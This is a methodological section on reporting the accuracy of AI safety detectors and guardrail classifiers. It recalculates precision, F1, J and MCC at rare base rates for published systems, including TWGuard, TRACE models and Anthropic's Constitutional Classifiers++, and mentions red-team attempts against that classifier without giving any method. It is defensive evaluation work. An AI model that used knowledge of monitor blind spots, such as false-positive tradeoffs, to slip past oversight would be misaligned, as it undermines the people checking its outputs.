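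## How detector quality is reported, and what a complete report contains

Papers on chatbot detectors, often called guardrail models, usually report precision, recall and F1 on test sets in which unsafe items are common. The test sets for agent detectors in the audit of eleven evaluations were similar, with attacks making up 16% to 86% of the mixed sets. Companies that run detectors on live traffic tend to publish how often the detector flags something. Neither kind of report is enough to predict how a detector will perform on a particular deployment's traffic.

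### Guardrail papers

Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese Mandarin. The detector, also called TWGuard, checks users' prompts rather than model outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. Chu and colleagues set the unsafe share of their 665 test prompts to 20%, as in the paper that introduced Llama Guard.

The published results include precision, recall, false positive rate and F1, which is enough to work out the counts. Two more variants were trained on data that was about half unsafe, one of them with extra unsafe prompts written by a language model. The last column gives F1 recalculated for a stream in which one prompt in a thousand is unsafe.

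| Detector | Catches, of 133 | False alarms, of 532 | J | F1 at 20% | F1 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 75 | 14 | 0.538 | 0.676 | 0.04 |
| TWGuard | 125 | 1 | 0.938 | 0.965 | 0.49 |
| Balanced training, extra prompts | 128 | 5 | 0.953 | 0.962 | 0.17 |
| Balanced training, no extra prompts | 130 | 9 | 0.961 | 0.956 | 0.10 |

On the test set, the F1 scores of TWGuard and its two variants are within 0.01 of each other. At a base rate of one in a thousand, TWGuard's F1 is almost five times that of the last variant, although the three rank in the opposite order by J. The recalculated scores support Chu and colleagues' view that the difference in false positives matters most in practice.

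TWGuard's false positive rate is based on a single false alarm, so its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 1.1%. At a base rate of one in a thousand, F1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.83, even if the measured recall is exact.

The paper's estimate of the natural base rate is also doubtful. The full dataset is 7.18% unsafe, which Chu and colleagues describe as typical of real conversations with chatbots. But of its 1,302 unsafe prompts, a language model wrote 633 and 621 came from bulletin board posts. Only 48 came from the 21,012 different prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot, a rate of 0.23%. The automatic screening that selected prompts for labelling may have missed some unsafe ones, but the chatbot's true rate could still be far below 7%.

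*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 5,000 records, each containing a prompt, the reasoning a model wrote before answering, and its final response. The paper reports that 57% of the prompts, 46% of the reasoning traces and 45% of the final responses were unsafe.

Their main results table gives only F1, which leaves the false positive rate almost unknown. Qwen3Guard-8B has an F1 of 83.64% on final responses. At a base rate of 45%, that score is compatible with any false positive rate from zero to about 32%, depending on recall. Four of the 18 models have an F1 on final responses below 62%, which a detector would get by flagging everything.

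Wu and colleagues plot the error rates of all the models in a chart and state them in the text for the two with the best balance:

| Detector and material | Recall | False positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B, prompts | 90.4% | 9.1% | 0.912 | 0.019 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, reasoning | 86.4% | 15.8% | 0.843 | 0.011 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B, final responses | 89.4% | 14.8% | 0.861 | 0.012 |

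If one output in a thousand is unsafe, only about one flag in 166 would be correct at the error rates in the last row. This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic, because some of the safe responses in the test answer harmful prompts and are therefore likely hard negatives.

Some papers do this recalculation, as *PreAct-Bench* did at a base rate of 8%. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, reports precision at three base rates. Its two fine-tuned detectors have precisions of 0.893 and 0.813 with nine harmless inputs per attack, but only 0.070 and 0.038 with 999. These values imply likelihood ratios of about 75 and 39, which a reader can use to calculate precision at any other base rate.

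### Recovering a missing false positive rate

If a paper gives F1, recall and the base rate of the test set, the F1 formula can be rearranged to find the false positive rate:

F = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [T × (2 ÷ F1 − 1) − 1]

Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 0.564 and an F1 of 0.676 on the Taiwanese test set, where the base rate was 20%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. 2 ÷ 0.676 − 1 = 1.959
2. 0.564 × 1.959 − 1 = 0.105
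3. 0.105 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.026

This matches the published false positive rate of 2.6%. Because recall and F1 are rounded to three decimal places, the rate could be from 2.56% to 2.67%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Rounding recall and F1 matters more when the detector is very good. Chu and colleagues report both to three decimal places for TWGuard, which puts its false positive rate between 0.17% and 0.24%. If they had rounded to 0.94 and 0.97, the rate could have been anything from zero to 0.34%. Precision at a base rate of one in a thousand would then be somewhere between 22% and 100%, a range too wide to be useful.

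On a balanced test set with recall and F1 both near 0.9, rounding them to two decimals can move the false positive rate recovered from them by about 1.7 percentage points in either direction. A detector for a stream with rare unsafe outputs needs a false positive rate well below 1.7%. The formula also fails if the published F1 is an average over several categories or test runs, because such an average doesn't come from a single set of counts.

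A reader can find a missing base rate in a similar way, by dividing the odds that a flag is correct by the likelihood ratio:

π ÷ (1 − π) = [P ÷ (1 − P)] ÷ (T ÷ F)

This gives a base rate of 53%, not 57%, for PolyGuard-8B's results on the *TRACE* prompts. The 57% probably describes the 1,993 different prompts, while the 5,000 records repeat many of them.

The base rate affects one of the paper's conclusions. Wu and colleagues compare F1 scores and conclude that guardrail models judge prompts more accurately than final responses, and reasoning traces least accurately. YuFeng-XGuard-8B, for example, scored 88.3% on prompts, 86.1% on final responses and 84.3% on reasoning. But prompts were unsafe most often, which raises F1. At a base rate of 53%, the same error rates would give this model an F1 of 88.4% on final responses and 86.3% on reasoning. The gap between prompts and responses would disappear,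 and the gap between prompts and reasoning would halve.

The same arithmetic can expose mistakes. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) describes how to check whether an experiment could have produced its published scores. *Performance metrics in machine learning* explains that a reader who knows the class sizes can list every possible pair of catches and correct passes and keep those that match all the published scores after rounding. For TWGuard, only the pair of 125 catches and 531 correct passes matches. If no pair matches, the scores can't all describe the same set of results.

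*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) examined 2,456 published results on predicting software defects. For 823 of them, about a third, the papers didn't give enough information to rebuild the table of outcomes.

### Flag rates from a production system

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where it monitored Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic but did not block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries, while Anthropic had reported 0.38% for an earlier system.

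The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates the improvement. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier system, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the new system's rate is only about a third lower. Two intermediate designs flagged less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%. These figures come from different periods and models, so traffic differences may explain part of the gaps. The final system's clearer advantage is that it needs only 3.5% of the extra computation that the rebuilt system does.

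Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the rebuilt system and the first intermediate design so that each flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. In production, the rebuilt system flagged 0.073% and the intermediate design flagged 0.038%, so setting the same flag rate on WildChat didn't give them the same rate in use.

A flag rate includes both correct flags and false alarms, so it is close to the false positive rate only if most flags are false. The next table shows four detectors that each flag 500 exchanges in a million, the same rate as Anthropic's system. The base rates and recalls are invented.

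| Unsafe exchanges per million | Recall | Catches | False alarms | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 491 | 0.049% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 1 | 499 | 0.050% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 0.90 | 450 | 50 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.10 | 50 | 450 | 0.045% | 10% |

If only 10 exchanges in a million are unsafe, the flag rate almost equals the false positive rate. If 500 are unsafe, the false positive rate can be a tenth of the flag rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. The two descriptions agree only if nearly every flag is false. If many flags are correct, the refusal rate for harmless queries is below 0.05%, and the summary makes the system look worse than it is.

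The flag rate also doesn't determine recall, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues measured protection separately by paying people to try to defeat the system, and those testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. That is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat, but it doesn't show what share of the unsafe exchanges in ordinary traffic the system stops, and the paper gives no figure for this.

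### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Some researchers would replace both F1 and J with a third score. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, recommend the MCC as the default for yes-or-no classifiers. It is the ordinary statistical correlation between the true labels and the detector's verdicts. With a for catches, b for false alarms, c for misses and d for correct passes:

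MCC = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for random flagging. Chicco and colleagues favour it because a high score requires high recall, high specificity, high precision and a high share of safe items among those not flagged. A high J guarantees high recall and specificity but only one of the other two rates, while a high F1 guarantees only high precision and recall.

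When unsafe outputs are rare, the argument against J is strong because a high J does not guarantee high precision. Nearly all unflagged outputs are safe whatever the detector does (99.99% for the example detector). The argument against F1 is weak. F1 leaves out specificity and the share of unflagged outputs that are safe, but when unsafe outputs are rare, a detector with high precision and recall must also have a very low false positive rate, so both will be high anyway.

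Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proved that the MCC approaches √(precision × recall) as the number of correct passes grows without limit. At a base rate of one in a thousand, the example detector has an MCC of 0.271, and the geometric mean of its precision and recall is 0.273. When unsafe outputs are rare, the MCC is therefore another way of averaging precision and recall.

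It also depends on the base rate, as its relation to J shows:

MCC = J × √{π(1 − π) ÷ [flag rate × (1 − flag rate)]}

The example detector has an MCC of 0.89 at a base rate of 50%, 0.65 at 1%, 0.27 at 0.1% and 0.09 at 0.01%. On a balanced test set the MCC is almost the same as J, so it doesn't show what will happen when unsafe outputs are rare. Chicco and colleagues give a similar example at a base rate of about one in a thousand, with 100 catches, one miss and 5,000 false alarms among 99,900 negative items. J is 0.94, but the MCC is 0.136. They caution against taking the low MCC to mean random guessing, since a positive result makes the condition about 19 times as likely as before.

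They prefer J for three purposes, including studies in which classifying the existing items correctly matters more than how trustworthy each verdict is. Another is measuring how far a classifier is from random guessing, because J always equals the informed share in a mixture like Peirce's, but the MCC can differ from it.

The remaining purpose is comparing classifiers tested on different datasets. Suppose classifier A has a recall and specificity of 0.7 and is tested on balanced data, while B has 0.8 for both and is tested on data with a base rate of 5%. The MCCs would be 0.4 for A and 0.3 for B, although B is better on either dataset. Guardrail researchers often choose their own share of unsafe items, so this exception covers many comparisons that a reader might want to make.

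The MCC is useful for choosing a judge to compare how often two models misbehave. If the models' rates are close together, the number of outputs needed from each is approximately:

outputs needed = outputs needed with a perfect judge ÷ MCC²

Here the MCC has to be calculated at the models' own base rate. The earlier comparison of models with rates of 0.1% and 0.2% required about 23,500 outputs with a perfect judge. At a rate between those two, the sensitive judge has an MCC of 0.149 and the strict judge has an MCC of 0.598. Dividing 23,500 by the square of each MCC gives about 1,060,000 outputs for the sensitive judge and 66,000 for the strict judge, the same as the full calculation. J wrongly ranked the sensitive judge above the strict one.

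The MCC is less helpful than precision for an alert queue, because an MCC of 0.27 has no direct meaning for the alert reviewers.

### A full report for the example detector

Suppose the developers test the example detector on 500 unsafe and 10,000 safe outputs, as in the enriched test set described earlier. The table shows what they could publish. The threshold and the breakdown of safe outputs are invented for illustration, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

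| Item | Result | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Detector version, monitored model version and test date; each item is one reply | Deciding whether the results still apply |
| Threshold | 0.83, the lowest that flagged at most 1% of 20,000 safe outputs from earlier traffic | Repeating the test; checking that nobody tuned the threshold on the test set |
| Recall | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92); 450 of 500 unsafe outputs from user reports and adversarial tests | Estimating misses |
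| False positive rate | 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%); 100 of 10,000 random safe outputs | Estimating false alarms |
| False positive rate, hard negatives | 20% (16% to 25%); 60 of 300 | Adjusting for a different mix of traffic |
| False positive rate, other safe outputs | 0.41% (0.30% to 0.56%); 40 of 9,700 | Adjusting for a different mix of traffic |
| Youden's J | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.91) | Comparing detectors tested at different base rates on similar items |
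| Estimated base rate | 0.10% (0.06% to 0.15%); 20 of 20,000 random outputs, labelled by people who could not see the flags | Choosing a column in the next table |
| Flag rate in use | 1.1% in the first month; 1.09% expected | Noticing changes after launch |

The results that depend on the base rate need a table of their own:

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% (estimated) | Base rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
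| Precision | 0.48 (0.43 to 0.53) | 0.083 (0.069 to 0.099) | 0.009 (0.007 to 0.011) |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.018 |
| Alerts per million outputs | 18,900 | 10,890 | 10,089 |
| Misses per million outputs | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The report's figures for alerts, precision and misses are meant for whoever runs the alert queue. F1 at the estimated base rate is useful mainly for comparison with papers that report only F1.

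Small errors in the false positive rate can greatly change the number of alerts. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter with a false positive rate of 1%, which sends 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. If the rate is really 1.5%, the filter sends 750.

If a report gives separate false positive rates for hard negatives and other safe outputs, another company can adapt the results to its own mix of outputs, using the same calculation as for the detector of hijacked agents. In the example, 3% of the safe outputs are hard negatives. For a medical chatbot where 10% are, the overall false positive rate would be 2.4%, and at a base rate of one in a thousand, precision would fall from one correct alert in 12 to about one in 27. Kramár and colleagues recorded their probes' false positive rates separately for hard negatives, for harmless prompts that tend to set off detectors,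 and for random traffic.

The developers should state that recall in the stream may differ from recall on user reports and adversarial tests, and that the interval doesn't cover this uncertainty. If they have labelled a sample of unflagged outputs, they should also publish the result.

Developers should also publish recall and the false positive rate at several other thresholds. A customer who considers a miss much worse or much less serious than the developers do may want a different threshold, and can't work out its error rates from the results at just one.

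Reports this detailed are feasible. For each detector they tested, Abbasi and colleagues published recall, the false positive rate, precision at a 2% attack rate with an interval, and the number of alerts per 1,000 sessions. Their neural network would raise 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, with a precision of 0.238 (0.184 to 0.328). Their text classifier raised no false alarms in the test, so its measured precision was 1.000, but they noted that the true value could be as low as 0.771.

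If a paper has room for only one line of results, the four counts are more useful than any score calculated from them, provided the paper also describes where the items came from. Readers can use the counts to calculate recall, the false positive rate, J, their intervals, and precision and F1 at any base rate. For TWGuard, the line would be "125 of 133 unsafe prompts caught, 1 of 532 safe prompts flagged."
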